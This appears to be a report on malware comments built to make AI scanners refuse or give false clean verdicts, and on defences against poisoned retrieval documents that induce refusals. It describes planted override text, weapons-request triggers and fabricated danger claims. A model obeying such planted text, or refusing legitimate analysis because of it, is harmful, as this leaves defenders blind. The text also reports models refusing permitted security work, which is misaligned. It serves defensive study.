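Malware authors plant refusal triggers to stop an AI scanner before it reports what their code does, much as site owners plant them to keep AI systems from reading their pages. In 2026, security companies found such triggers in the malicious Hades Python packages and in a script from a Russia-aligned group. In both cases the author put the trigger in a comment, which is text that the computer skips when it runs the code but that a model still reads when it scans the file. The file is dangerous, but scanning it is harmless and useful, so a refusal to scan it counts as provoked.

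Earlier malware authors used prompts to try to make scanners return a wrong verdict. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a prototype whose author planted a prompt telling the model to ignore all previous instructions. The prompt failed against some of the models Check Point tested.

### Weapons text in the Hades packages

Hades belongs to Shai-Hulud, a family of self-spreading malware that has infected software packages since September 2025. Developers build programs from packages that other people publish in public repositories, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. The malware steals passwords and access keys from a developer's computer, then uses them to publish more infected packages.

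On 8 June 2026, attackers published infected versions of six bioinformatics packages on PyPI in less than a minute. *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026) describes the JavaScript file that contained the malware, which is about 5.4 megabytes. The first 99 lines are a comment, and the malicious code is on line 101. The comment imitates a secret briefing, claims that the safety rules of the AI model reading it no longer apply, and asks for help with biological and nuclear weapons.

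The malware author benefits if the model refuses the request about weapons and never reports on line 101. The author has no use for an answer, even though the request looks like a jailbreak. MutedRAG, the attack by Suo and colleagues, also works by putting a harmful request where a model will find it.

That explanation of the comment is an inference, and the companies that examined the malware do not all agree on it. In the security company Socket's report, *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, Boychenko (2026) writes that the comment "appears designed for AI-mediated analysis". He expects it to make a weak scanner refuse, confuse its model, fill the model's input with irrelevant text or lead to a hasty verdict. Raj, of the security company Endor Labs, considers the comment padding that spoils the part of the file scanners read first, and does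 not mention refusals.

A third company, StepSecurity, found different text, according to Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution*: instructions for any model to ignore the code and report the package as clean. Zscaler therefore lists the case as a false clean verdict and treats refusal as a separate way for a scanner to fail. Both descriptions may be right, since Zscaler lists two versions of the JavaScript file and the companies may have looked at different ones, or a single comment may contain both kinds of text. The aim of the text matters for the defence, because a model that resists planted instructions won't return the false verdict but may still refuse to discuss weapons.

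It is also unclear who added the comment. Zscaler attributes the earlier waves to a group called TeamPCP, but on 12 May 2026 somebody published the malware's complete source code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. The comment appeared four weeks later, so a copycat could have written it.

Boychenko counted 23 infected package versions in this wave, on top of 37 that Socket had already reported. SecurityWeek cites StepSecurity's count of at least 29 packages. Not all the packages contained the trigger. Socket's AI scanner described one Hades package in detail, but this doesn't show that the trigger fails, because that package lacked the JavaScript file containing the trigger comment.

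### GuardBreaker

In August and September 2026, ESET described a simpler trigger, which it named GuardBreaker. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, had used it in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The trigger is a comment in a script that asks for help with building a nuclear weapon. The rest of the script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a program used only by this group to download more malware.

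Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) reports that UAC-0099 typically attacks the transport and energy sectors and has passed targets on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. In July, Ukraine's computer emergency team had described the malware that UAC-0099 installs in this way, so defenders had other ways to recognise the attack.

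ESET infers the comment's purpose from its wording and from the group's habits. The comment has no effect when the script runs, so its author must have expected something or somebody to read it. In other recent attacks, UAC-0099 checked whether the victim's computer was running IDA or Wireshark, which analysts use to examine software and network traffic. A group this careful to avoid human analysts may well have thought of AI scanners too. But ESET does not report that the target used an AI scanner, or that the comment stopped one.

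### The steps between a comment and an infection

The trigger helps a malware author only if several things happen in sequence. The table separates what researchers have observed from what they have inferred.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The author puts a trigger in the malware | Observed in the Hades packages and GuardBreaker |
| A scanner passes the comment to a model together with the code | Inferred, since no report identifies a victim's scanner |
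| The model or its safety filter refuses | Observed in Cohen's tests, but not at a victim |
| The scanner gives no verdict | Inferred from the refusal |
| Other software fails open and lets the file through | Inferred; Cohen and Zscaler warn of this without naming a product |
| Somebody installs malware that the scanner would have caught | No evidence |

Raj's description of the six packages includes evidence of infections, but it doesn't fill the gap in the last row. About 20 minutes after the attackers published the packages, stolen data began to arrive in their account on the code-sharing site GitHub, so somebody had installed the malware. But many developers install packages without scanning them, so the trigger may not have played any part.

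Despite the trigger, PyPI quarantined each of the six packages 3 to 23 minutes after publication, according to Raj's times. The attackers had uploaded them with a JavaScript tool that Python developers don't normally use for this, a warning sign that a scanner can detect without reading the file. But malicious files that AI scanners let through are less likely to appear in company reports, so the known cases probably overstate how often defenders catch such files.

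### Which products stopped

Cohen, a researcher at the software company JFrog, came closest to showing that a trigger works on named products. He took an npm package from the wider Shai-Hulud campaign that had text about weapons at the top. He gave the same file to several models through chatbots, developer interfaces (APIs) and the coding agent Claude Code, and on a local computer.

Claude's safety filter blocked the analysis every time, however Cohen supplied the file. Gemini's filter blocked it through the API, but Gemini's chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and pointed out the planted text and the hidden code. Cohen attributed the difference to whether a filter ran before the analysis, not to how capable the model was.

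In the blocked cases, Cohen could watch the response as it appeared. The model had already started to warn correctly about the suspicious code, and sometimes about the planted text as well, when the filter replaced the whole response with a refusal.

Cohen also argues that the trigger's position matters less than it seems, because a filter that checks the whole file would also react to it at the end. Putting the trigger at the top helps the attacker against a scanner that reads the file in pieces, because the scanner stops before it reaches any malicious code and has no partial findings to report.

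Cohen doesn't report a control run without the planted text, so the malware itself may have triggered Claude's filter, since Anthropic's filters block some security work on purpose. He also doesn't give the number of runs, and he notes that the results will change as companies adjust their filters. The weapons text is still the most likely cause, because he found that it was the kind of content safety filters screen for.

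News reports add little to this. Ferreira (2026), in *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, mentions a user on X whose chat was paused when they had Anthropic's Fable model scan the malware, but warns that this was not a scientific test. WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary* (2026) is more careful than many headlines and says only that the text may influence a model that treats it as instructions.

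Claude and Gemini are general-purpose products, and none of these reports shows that a trigger stopped a commercial malware scanner or caused a company to let a file in. The reports also describe only attempts to get dangerous files past a scanner, not attempts to get harmless ones blocked.

### Talos's 84 samples

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, by Fetterman (2026) of Cisco's threat research group Talos, gives the broadest count of malware with text meant for AI analysts. Talos collected 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026 and sorted them into four families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. In tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs.

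Fetterman counts any malware that contains natural-language instructions to influence automated analysis, and an outcome can favour the attacker without a refusal, so that figure is not a refusal rate. FRUITSHELL, the earliest of the four families, is a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a two-line comment, addressed to AI systems, stating that there is no need to analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers. A model that believes this reports the file as clean without refusing anything, and its safety training plays no part.

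The 35% also applies only to the best techniques, so a typical planted text presumably does worse. Fetterman calls such text cheap to add but inconsistent in its effect. For malware that spreads through many packages, an inconsistent trick can still be worth using. If each of six packages had an independent 35% chance of getting past a scanner, the chance that at least one would get through is

1 − 0.65⁶ ≈ 0.92

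In practice the chances would not be independent, because packages with the same text tend to succeed or fail together. The scanner would also have to be the only check.

The FRUITSHELL comment spread by copying. In the 15 months after the first sample appeared on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files, Talos found the same wording in nine other scripts from at least four unrelated authors. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one piece of evasion text to an instructor who teaches security staff to simulate attacks. The text appeared in unrelated malware within a year of its first confirmed use by attackers. Refusal triggers could spread the same way, since using GuardBreaker takes no more skill than copying a comment.

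The count of 84 does not show how common the practice is. Talos finds files with its own tool, CAIRN, which searches for traces of AI use such as planted prompts and the addresses of AI services. It could miss text that looks like an ordinary comment. A prompt-injection filter missed nearly all of TabooRAG's invented legal notices, even though they were in plain text. This weakens Fetterman's argument that planted text is always detectable because it must be in plain text for the model to read it, though the argument holds for the cases found so far, which are crude. A malware author could write a comment like TabooRAG's notices, perhaps falsely claiming that the code is under a court seal, and it would be much harder to tell from a real notice than those cases are.

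### Cloudflare's study of harmlessness claims

The largest published experiment on planted comments in malicious code also tested claims that the code was harmless. Cloudflare, which runs other people's code on its network, found a script with thousands of lines telling AI systems, in several languages, that it was safe (Cloudflare, 2026). Its researchers then added similar claims to 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive, and had seven models judge them in 18,400 calls.

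Without the comments, the models detected 67.3% of the scripts on average. Detection fell to 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of a file. It rose to 99% when they made up more than 25%, because the models took so many assurances as a sign of fraud. File size mattered more than the comments did. The models detected nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, regardless of the comments. A few comments make up less than 1% of a file mainly when the file is large, so file size may explain part of the drop at low comment shares.

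The study does not cover refusal triggers, and its design would have hidden their effect because Cloudflare excluded responses that did not follow the required format, which would normally include refusals. The result for large files may still be relevant to Hades, whose JavaScript file is well over 3 megabytes. A model could miss the malicious code in such a file even if it never refused, although Cloudflare's large files consisted mostly of harmless library code and may not be comparable.

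### Whether the model or the scanner is at fault

Some security researchers blame the safety rules. Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can't help with that*, warns that guardrails can end up helping attackers and argues that defenders must be able to adjust them to keep their advantage. Cisco Talos, for which he also writes, calls the work lost to refusals a "safety penalty" and advises companies to measure it. Defenders have reason to complain, because a malware author can use a model with no safety training, while a defender who relies on a commercial model has to accept its provider's rules.

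*A JavaScript Comment That Made AI Security Scanners Give Up on Analysis* (2026), an article on an independent blog, supports part of this complaint. It cites a university study in which models refused security prompts with attack-related terms 2.72 times more often than prompts with neutral terms, even when the user explained that the work was defensive. OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes that relax their cybersecurity rules for verified security professionals. The article objects that these programmes check who is using the model, not what the model is being asked to do. A verified analyst could also still get a refusal because the Hades and GuardBreaker comments contain requests about weapons, which fall outside the cybersecurity rules.

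Some sources blame badly designed scanners for turning a reasonable refusal into a security hole. Boychenko expects the trigger to work in "weak pipelines", but stresses that conventional methods still detect the malware. The blog article defends the safety training that protects ordinary chatbot users, and puts much of the blame on scanners that rely on one model alone to assess a file. ESET likewise insists that no single model should have the authority to declare code safe. Fetterman wants developers to build scanners that always treat text in a file as evidence, never as an instruction.

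Fetterman's rule would help most against comments like FRUITSHELL's, which work only if the model treats them as true or follows them. It would help less against the refusals Cohen saw. A scanner can instruct the model to treat everything in the file as material to examine, but a separate filter may still react to the weapons text. The company running the scanner can't change a filter that belongs to the model's provider.

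Whoever builds a scanner can decide what it does after a refusal, so if it treats the lack of a verdict as approval, the builder is mainly responsible for the files that get through. The provider is responsible for a smaller loss, because the defender has to do the withheld analysis in some other way.

Providers can't simply exempt text inside files from their filters, because a jailbreaker could then paste a request for weapons instructions into fake malware and ask for an "analysis" that answers it. A filter that checks only the response would partly avoid this problem, since a description of malicious code need not mention how to build a weapon. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen all described the file in Cohen's test, which at least shows that a model can read such a comment and continue with the task.

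Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, brought the Hades comment to a wider audience by quoting Socket's findings, without taking a side. One of his readers argued that attackers can always find text that triggers a filter during analysis but does nothing when the code runs. This seems right for any filter based only on a file's contents, but it need not hold for one that also takes into account what the user has asked the model to do with the file.

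Most of the companies in this debate sell security products, and their advice tends to match what they sell. ESET's article recommends having outside experts monitor a company's systems, a service ESET offers, and Zscaler's ends with how its own products detect the malware. Both companies benefit if readers conclude that a language model alone is not enough. Reports of what the malware contains are easier to trust than warnings about its effects, because Socket and Endor Labs, which compete with each other, describe the same kind of comment in the same packages. Anyone with a copy of the file could also repeat Cohen's test, preferably with and without the first 99 lines.

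## Tests of defences and what they cost

Defences that stop the crude attacks of 2024 mostly fail against TabooRAG, whose documents read like ordinary text and contain no instructions. Most of these defences also reject legitimate documents, lose answers or need extra model calls even when nobody is attacking.

### Screening the documents

A simple check looks for text that nobody would naturally write. It uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text x of n tokens, the formula is

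ppl(x) = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

where p is the probability that the model gives to the token xᵢ and the sum runs over all n tokens. A perplexity of 16 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between 16 equally likely tokens each time.

Shafran and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to calculate the perplexity of about 680 blocker documents from their search method and 250 clean documents. The average was 15.93 for the clean documents and 290.64 for the blocker documents. They report an AUC of 0.05 for the filter. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random document from one group above a random document from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0.05 is as good as 0.95 with the order reversed. A blocker document had the higher perplexity in about 95% of such pairs.

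The perplexity filter catches these documents because they consist largely of exclamation marks and stray tokens. It does not catch plain instructions or texts written by GPT-4 Turbo, which have normal perplexity. Li and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-2 and found that the perplexity of TabooRAG's documents overlapped with that of clean ones. For DEJA, the attack that causes vague answers, Zhang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.548 on Natural Questions, 0.760 on HotpotQA and 0.197 on the financial questions of FiQA. On FiQA, the planted documents were usually more predictable than the clean ones, so a perplexity filter would have discarded clean documents first.

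Other checks examine a document's content. The table shows how often, in percent, TabooRAG still blocked GPT-5.2 under each defence that Li and colleagues tried.

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 68.5 | 94.5 |
| Injection filter on new uploads | 73.1 | 67.8 | 76.0 |
| Injection filter on retrieved passages | 76.9 | 71.2 | 83.1 |
| Plausibility check on new uploads | 75.0 | 64.7 | 92.3 |
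| Fake-news classifier on new uploads | 53.7 | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Relevance check on retrieved passages | 71.3 | 66.7 | 78.5 |
| Rewording the question | 74.1 | 43.8 | 95.4 |
| Second check of each refusal | 75.9 | 66.0 | 93.8 |

Prompt-Guard, the injection filter, looks for planted instructions. When it screened new uploads, the search method's average jamming rate across nine models and three collections fell from 30.4% to 7.2%, while TabooRAG's fell only from 66.2% to 62.1%. When it screened the retrieved passages instead, TabooRAG's jamming rate was slightly higher on two collections than with no filter. Li and colleagues explain that the filter can remove genuine passages and leave the planted one, so the model has less evidence against the invented danger. Screening only new uploads avoids this, but assumes that the existing collection is clean.

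The plausibility check uses a small language model to judge whether "plausible" or "fabricated" better describes a document. The fake-news classifier was trained on news articles. Li and colleagues set both to pass about 95% of clean passages, so an operator who receives 1,000 honest uploads a day would lose about 50. The plausibility check passed 96.3% of TabooRAG's documents for Natural Questions, so it was no more likely to reject a planted document than an honest one. When the model writing the documents left out invented details such as dates, files and events, only 14.8% passed. An attacker can therefore pass this check by inventing such details, which takes no extra effort.

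The fake-news classifier did better on Natural Questions and HotpotQA but made almost no difference on MS MARCO. Li and colleagues suspect that the planted documents there read less like news.

All these checks examine the text but not who supplied it. A court order in an anonymous restaurant review is suspicious however well it is written. Zhang and colleagues, who developed DEJA, expect strict upload controls and checks on a document's origin to make such attacks harder. A review site that adopted these measures would get fewer reviews, because many honest customers will not prove who they are to complain about slow service.

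### Rewording the question or the document

The search method fits its blocking text to the exact wording of one question, so a system can try to defeat it by rewording the question first. Shafran and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 Turbo write five versions of each of 50 questions. In nearly every setting, the system still retrieved the blocker document for about 60% to 80% of the new versions, but the jamming rate was only 2% to 16%, so the blocking text mostly failed even when the model read it.

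Rewording also changed the results without an attack. Depending on the model, 5% to 14% of cases lost an answer that the original wording had produced, and 6% to 10% gained one. These effects nearly cancelled out on most models, but some users would still lose answers. Some of the remaining 2% to 16% may also come from the rewording rather than the blocker document.

One question was why people celebrate the festival of Holi "in hindi". GPT-4 Turbo translated the whole question into Hindi, and Llama 2 7B then treated it as a question about Passover. Rewording every question also requires an extra model call, which can delay the answer by several seconds.

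An attacker who expects this defence can tune a document on several wordings at once. With five wordings, the average search would need about 25,600 queries instead of 5,120. Needing that many queries would stop most outsiders, but an employee with unlimited access to a company system might complete the search.

Rewording questions is much less effective against natural-looking documents. TabooRAG's rate fell from 68.5% to 43.8% on MS MARCO but hardly changed on the other two collections. DEJA still produced vague answers to 91.3% of the reworded questions from Natural Questions, compared with 96.7% of the originals. These documents match the subject of a question, which rewording doesn't change.

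The system could reword the documents instead. Rewording cut the search method's jamming rate to below 10% in every case, because GPT-4 Turbo replaced most of the junk with normal text. Shafran and colleagues consider this defence unrealistic, since the operator would have to rewrite every document in the collection and would probably get worse answers. Rewriting the 2.6 million Wikipedia documents in their test one at a time, at one second each, would take 30 days. Rewording also seems unlikely to stop TabooRAG, because a faithful rewrite would keep details such as an invented court order.

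### Retrieving more documents

If a planted document has to outweigh the honest ones retrieved with it, jamming should be harder with nine honest documents than with four. Shafran and colleagues tested this on 50 questions by changing k, the number of documents the system retrieves. The table gives the search method's jamming rate in percent.

| Documents retrieved (k) | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
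| 3 | 60 | 72 |
| 5 | 66 | 39 |
| 7 | 59 | 38 |
| 10 | 51 | 26 |

The defence worked well on Vicuna and poorly on Llama 2. Prompt length may explain part of the change, because at k = 7 some prompts were already too long for the models. Models that accept longer prompts avoid this problem, but the operator still pays for the extra text on every question.

When planted documents look natural, retrieving more passages (a higher k) can help the attacker. TabooRAG's success rate on Natural Questions generally rose as k went from 1 to 10, because planted documents that ranked too low to be retrieved at a small k reached the model at a larger one. DEJA's success rate on Mistral 7B rose from 85.6% at k = 4 to 92.2% at k = 10. Retrieving more passages also raises the chance that one contains sensitive material nobody planted, as Sullutrone and colleagues found with religious texts.

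Adding correct documents to the collection had a much larger effect. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) took standard question sets and made two expanded versions of each, one with a medium number of extra texts that contained the right answer and one with a large number. They then ran the three attacks from the 2024 jamming experiments. The table shows the percentage of targeted questions from Natural Questions that got a refusal.

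| Attack | Original collection | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 85 | 3 | 2 |
| Text written by another LLM | 87 | 5 | 4 |
| Search | 59 | 1 | 1 |

The extra texts seem to have worked mainly by pushing the planted ones out of the search results. For the direct instruction, a score of how accurately the system retrieved the planted texts fell from 0.75 to 0.06. This would explain why adding correct documents directly to the prompt helped much less in Li and colleagues' test, where TabooRAG's document stayed in the prompt. The attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell by only 3 to 12 percentage points on eight of the nine models and rose slightly on GPT-5.2.

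A restaurant with 300 reviews about slow service is therefore better protected than one with three. For obscure questions, someone would have to find or write additional accurate documents. An attacker could also put more effort into raising his document's ranking. One of the benchmark's wrong-answer attacks tunes each planted text separately, and it still succeeded on 50% of questions after the medium expansion and 20% after the large one.

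Improving the search gave mixed results. Li and colleagues added word matching to the embedding search, and TabooRAG's success rate rose on all three collections, including from 68.5% to 86.9% on MS MARCO. They also tried rerankers, models that reorder the retrieved documents by comparing each one with the question. One reranker cut the success rate on HotpotQA from 94.5% to 70.8% but raised it slightly on Natural Questions. Another raised the Natural Questions rate to 89.8%. A better search can help the attacker because it finds documents closely related to the question, and he has written his document to be closely related to it.

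The benchmark also showed that attacks succeeded much less often on systems that decide for each question whether to search at all. A model that answers from memory never reads the planted document. But its answer also misses recent information, such as last week's reviews, so this defence suits an encyclopedia better than a review site.

### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Developers can train a model to read instructions in documents without following them. Shafran and colleagues tested two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign. Both separate the user's instruction from outside material in the prompt, then fine-tune the model on examples with planted instructions. StruQ trains the model to give the right response despite the planted instruction, and SecAlign also makes the wrong response less likely.

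The next table gives jamming rates in percent for attacks that aimed at a refusal citing missing information.

| Model | Attack | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | Search | 60 | 80 | 15 |
| Llama 7B | Instruction | 45 | 60 | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Search | 35 | 40 | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Instruction | 55 | 15 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | Search | 35 | 50 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | Instruction | 70 | 20 | 0 |

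With all three target sentences included, StruQ raised the search method's success rate in eight of nine settings, while SecAlign cut it to between 5% and 20%. Shafran and colleagues conclude that StruQ defeats planted instructions, but their figures support this only for Llama 3 and Mistral, where the rates fell to between 10% and 25%, and not for Llama 7B. Each rate is based on only 20 questions, so the rise from 35% to 40% represents one question. The largest rise, from 25% to 65% on Mistral, represents eight questions and is harder to attribute to chance.

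SecAlign is the most effective defence in these tests, but its developers acknowledge that it may also make a model ignore legitimate instructions. Shafran and colleagues did not measure how well the defended models answered ordinary questions, so their results show how well the defences worked but not whether they made the models less useful.

### Why a false claim gets past this training

Even a model that never followed instructions in documents would remain vulnerable to a fabricated risk context. In the songwriter example, the planted document contains no instruction for the training to block. The model withholds the name because of the claim about harassers, and withholding it would be sensible if that claim were true.

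Training a model to disregard every warning in a document would be worse. If a document correctly reports that a manufacturer has recalled a brand of baby food, the model should not recommend that brand. A true recall notice and an invented one have the same form, so the system needs some other way to tell them apart. It might check whether the notice appears on the relevant authority's site, or whether any other document mentions it. Either check takes an extra search and will sometimes fail to confirm a real notice published an hour ago.

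Li and colleagues did not test StruQ or SecAlign against TabooRAG. SecAlign might help somewhat, because it reduced the effect of the search method's junk text, which, like TabooRAG's documents, contains no instruction. But unlike the junk text, those documents give the model an intelligible reason to refuse.

### Answering from each document separately

A planted document can influence the whole answer because the model reads it together with the legitimate ones. A system could instead have the model answer from each document separately and then combine the answers, so the planted document would affect only one of the separate answers.

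The outcome depends on how the system combines the answers it gets from each document. Suppose the review site retrieves five reviews and the model answers from each one separately. Two complain about slow service, two don't mention it, and the fifth, written by the owner, provokes a refusal. The model produces two answers, two replies of "I don't know" and one refusal. A majority vote would leave the visitor without an answer, because three of the five results are non-answers. If the system ignores non-answers, she learns about the slow service. But the same rule helps an attacker who wants to spread a false claim, since the system will repeat it whenever the honest documents don't address the question.

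For this reason, a test against wrong answers does not show whether a defence stops refusals. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues tests seven defences against both kinds of attack. Defences that changed the prompt or the retrieval procedure worked well against refusals but gave limited protection against wrong answers. Those that tried to detect planted texts had almost no effect on most attacks. Combining the two types worked better than using either alone, but still stopped only some of the attacks. The benchmark's refusal attacks use designs from 2024, so these results may not hold for attacks that fabricate risks.

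Answering from each document separately also requires more model calls, at least five per question instead of one when k is 5. The system will struggle with questions like those in HotpotQA, whose answers depend on facts from two different documents.

A version that uses less computation does this only after a refusal. The system asks the question again five times and leaves out a different document each time. If it gets an answer only when one particular document is missing, that document is the likely cause. This fails when an attacker has planted several documents that each cause a refusal. The system should also repeat each run, because refusals vary by chance.

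A genuine recall notice would stand out just as a planted document would, so a system that automatically deleted suspect documents would remove a warning users need. The system can safely set the document aside for a test run, but a person should review it before the system deletes it or shows the user an answer that ignores it.

### What to do after a refusal

The surrounding software can also treat a refusal as a problem to investigate. Most of the steps below are advice, and only the automatic check has been tested directly.

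| Step | Basis | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record refusals separately from normal answers | Advice from Anthropic | Staff time to read the records |
| Remove the text that caused the refusal and ask again | Advice from Anthropic for filter refusals | Lost context, or a lost warning |
| Ask a second model | Advice from Anthropic, with indirect evidence from transfer tests | One more call per refusal |
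| Have a model check whether the refusal is justified | Test by Li and colleagues, with almost no effect | One more call per refusal |
| Pass the case to a person | Advice from Cohen and ESET | Staff time and delay |

The automatic check gave GPT-5.2 the question, all the retrieved documents and the refusal, and rejected the refusal if GPT-5.2 judged that the documents didn't support it. This lowered the TabooRAG attack's success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. GPT-5.2 usually accepted the refusal because its input contained the same invented danger that the refusing model had received.

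A checker given only the question might do better. GPT-5.2 classed most of the test questions as far from any risk when given only the questions, so it would have had little basis for accepting a safety refusal. But such a checker would also reject refusals justified by something in the documents, such as a real confidentiality notice in a company's files.

How much a second model helps depends on the attack. Documents from the search method rarely worked on another model, so a second model would usually answer. A second model may also help when a filter caused the refusal, as Cohen's malware test suggests.

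For TabooRAG, the agreement between models allows a rough estimate. If two models each refuse a share p of the attacked questions and their agreement is κ, the share that both refuse is

p² + κ × p × (1 − p)

TabooRAG caused models to refuse 66% of questions on average, and the average agreement between models (κ) was 0.25. For two models with these averages, both would refuse about 49% of the questions (0.66² + 0.25 × 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.49). The second model would therefore answer only about a quarter of the questions the first refused. A system that keeps trying models until one answers will also end up using the least cautious model for requests it should refuse.

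A single user sees only the refusal, but an operator can compare it with earlier answers. If the system stores each question with its answer and the documents it retrieved, the operator can find questions that used to get answers and now get refusals, then check which document arrived in between. This needs no extra model calls, though it works only if somebody asked the question before the attack. Searching for refusals will also miss most of DEJA's vague answers.

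### What escalation costs

Having a person review the files an AI scanner refuses avoids the choice between letting unchecked files through and blocking harmless ones, but it lets an attacker target the reviewer's time. Suppose a company's scanner checks 10,000 files a day and normally refuses 20. An attacker who sends 500 more files, each with text that makes the scanner refuse, adds 500 files to the reviewer's usual 20.

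If the system fails open, 520 files reach the staff unchecked. If it fails closed, it holds all 520, including the 20 ordinary ones. If it escalates, no file passes unchecked, but the queue for human review grows from 20 to 520.

At ten minutes per file, the normal queue takes one analyst 3 hours and 20 minutes. The larger one, which the attacker can create just by copying the same few lines into 500 files, takes almost 87 hours, or a full eight-hour day for about eleven analysts. A single analyst would clear 48 files on the first day. With 20 ordinary refusals still arriving every day, she would need about 17 more working days to clear the rest, even if the attacker sent no more files.

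He may also want to hide a dangerous file in the queue. If it is one of the 500 files and the analyst picks files at random, she has about a 9% chance of reaching it on the first day. The file can do no harm while it is in the queue, but managers under pressure to clear the backlog may tell her to spend two minutes on each file instead of ten.

The company would at least notice an attack of this size, because the share of refused files would jump from 0.2% to 5%. A smaller attack is harder to notice. Five extra refusals a day look like normal variation but are enough to delay five particular contracts or invoices.

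Cohen advises trying conventional analysis and an isolated test environment as well as human review, which suggests a way to shorten the queue. If automatic tools settled 90% of the refused files, 52 would remain, slightly more than one analyst's day of work. The company could also group files that contain the same text and decide on them together. This works against copied comments like those in the Hades packages, but less well against an attacker who has an LLM write a different text for each file. At TabooRAG's average of about 17,000 tokens per document, 500 texts would take roughly 8.6 million tokens.

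Another option is to review files from known senders first. Regular customers and suppliers would then get their files through quickly, but a new customer's harmless file could wait for weeks behind the attacker's files.

A review site cannot have staff read the reviews every time its model declines to summarise them. It could instead show the visitor the five retrieved reviews below the refusal. This needs no extra model call, and the visitor could read the complaints herself, along with the odd text the owner added.
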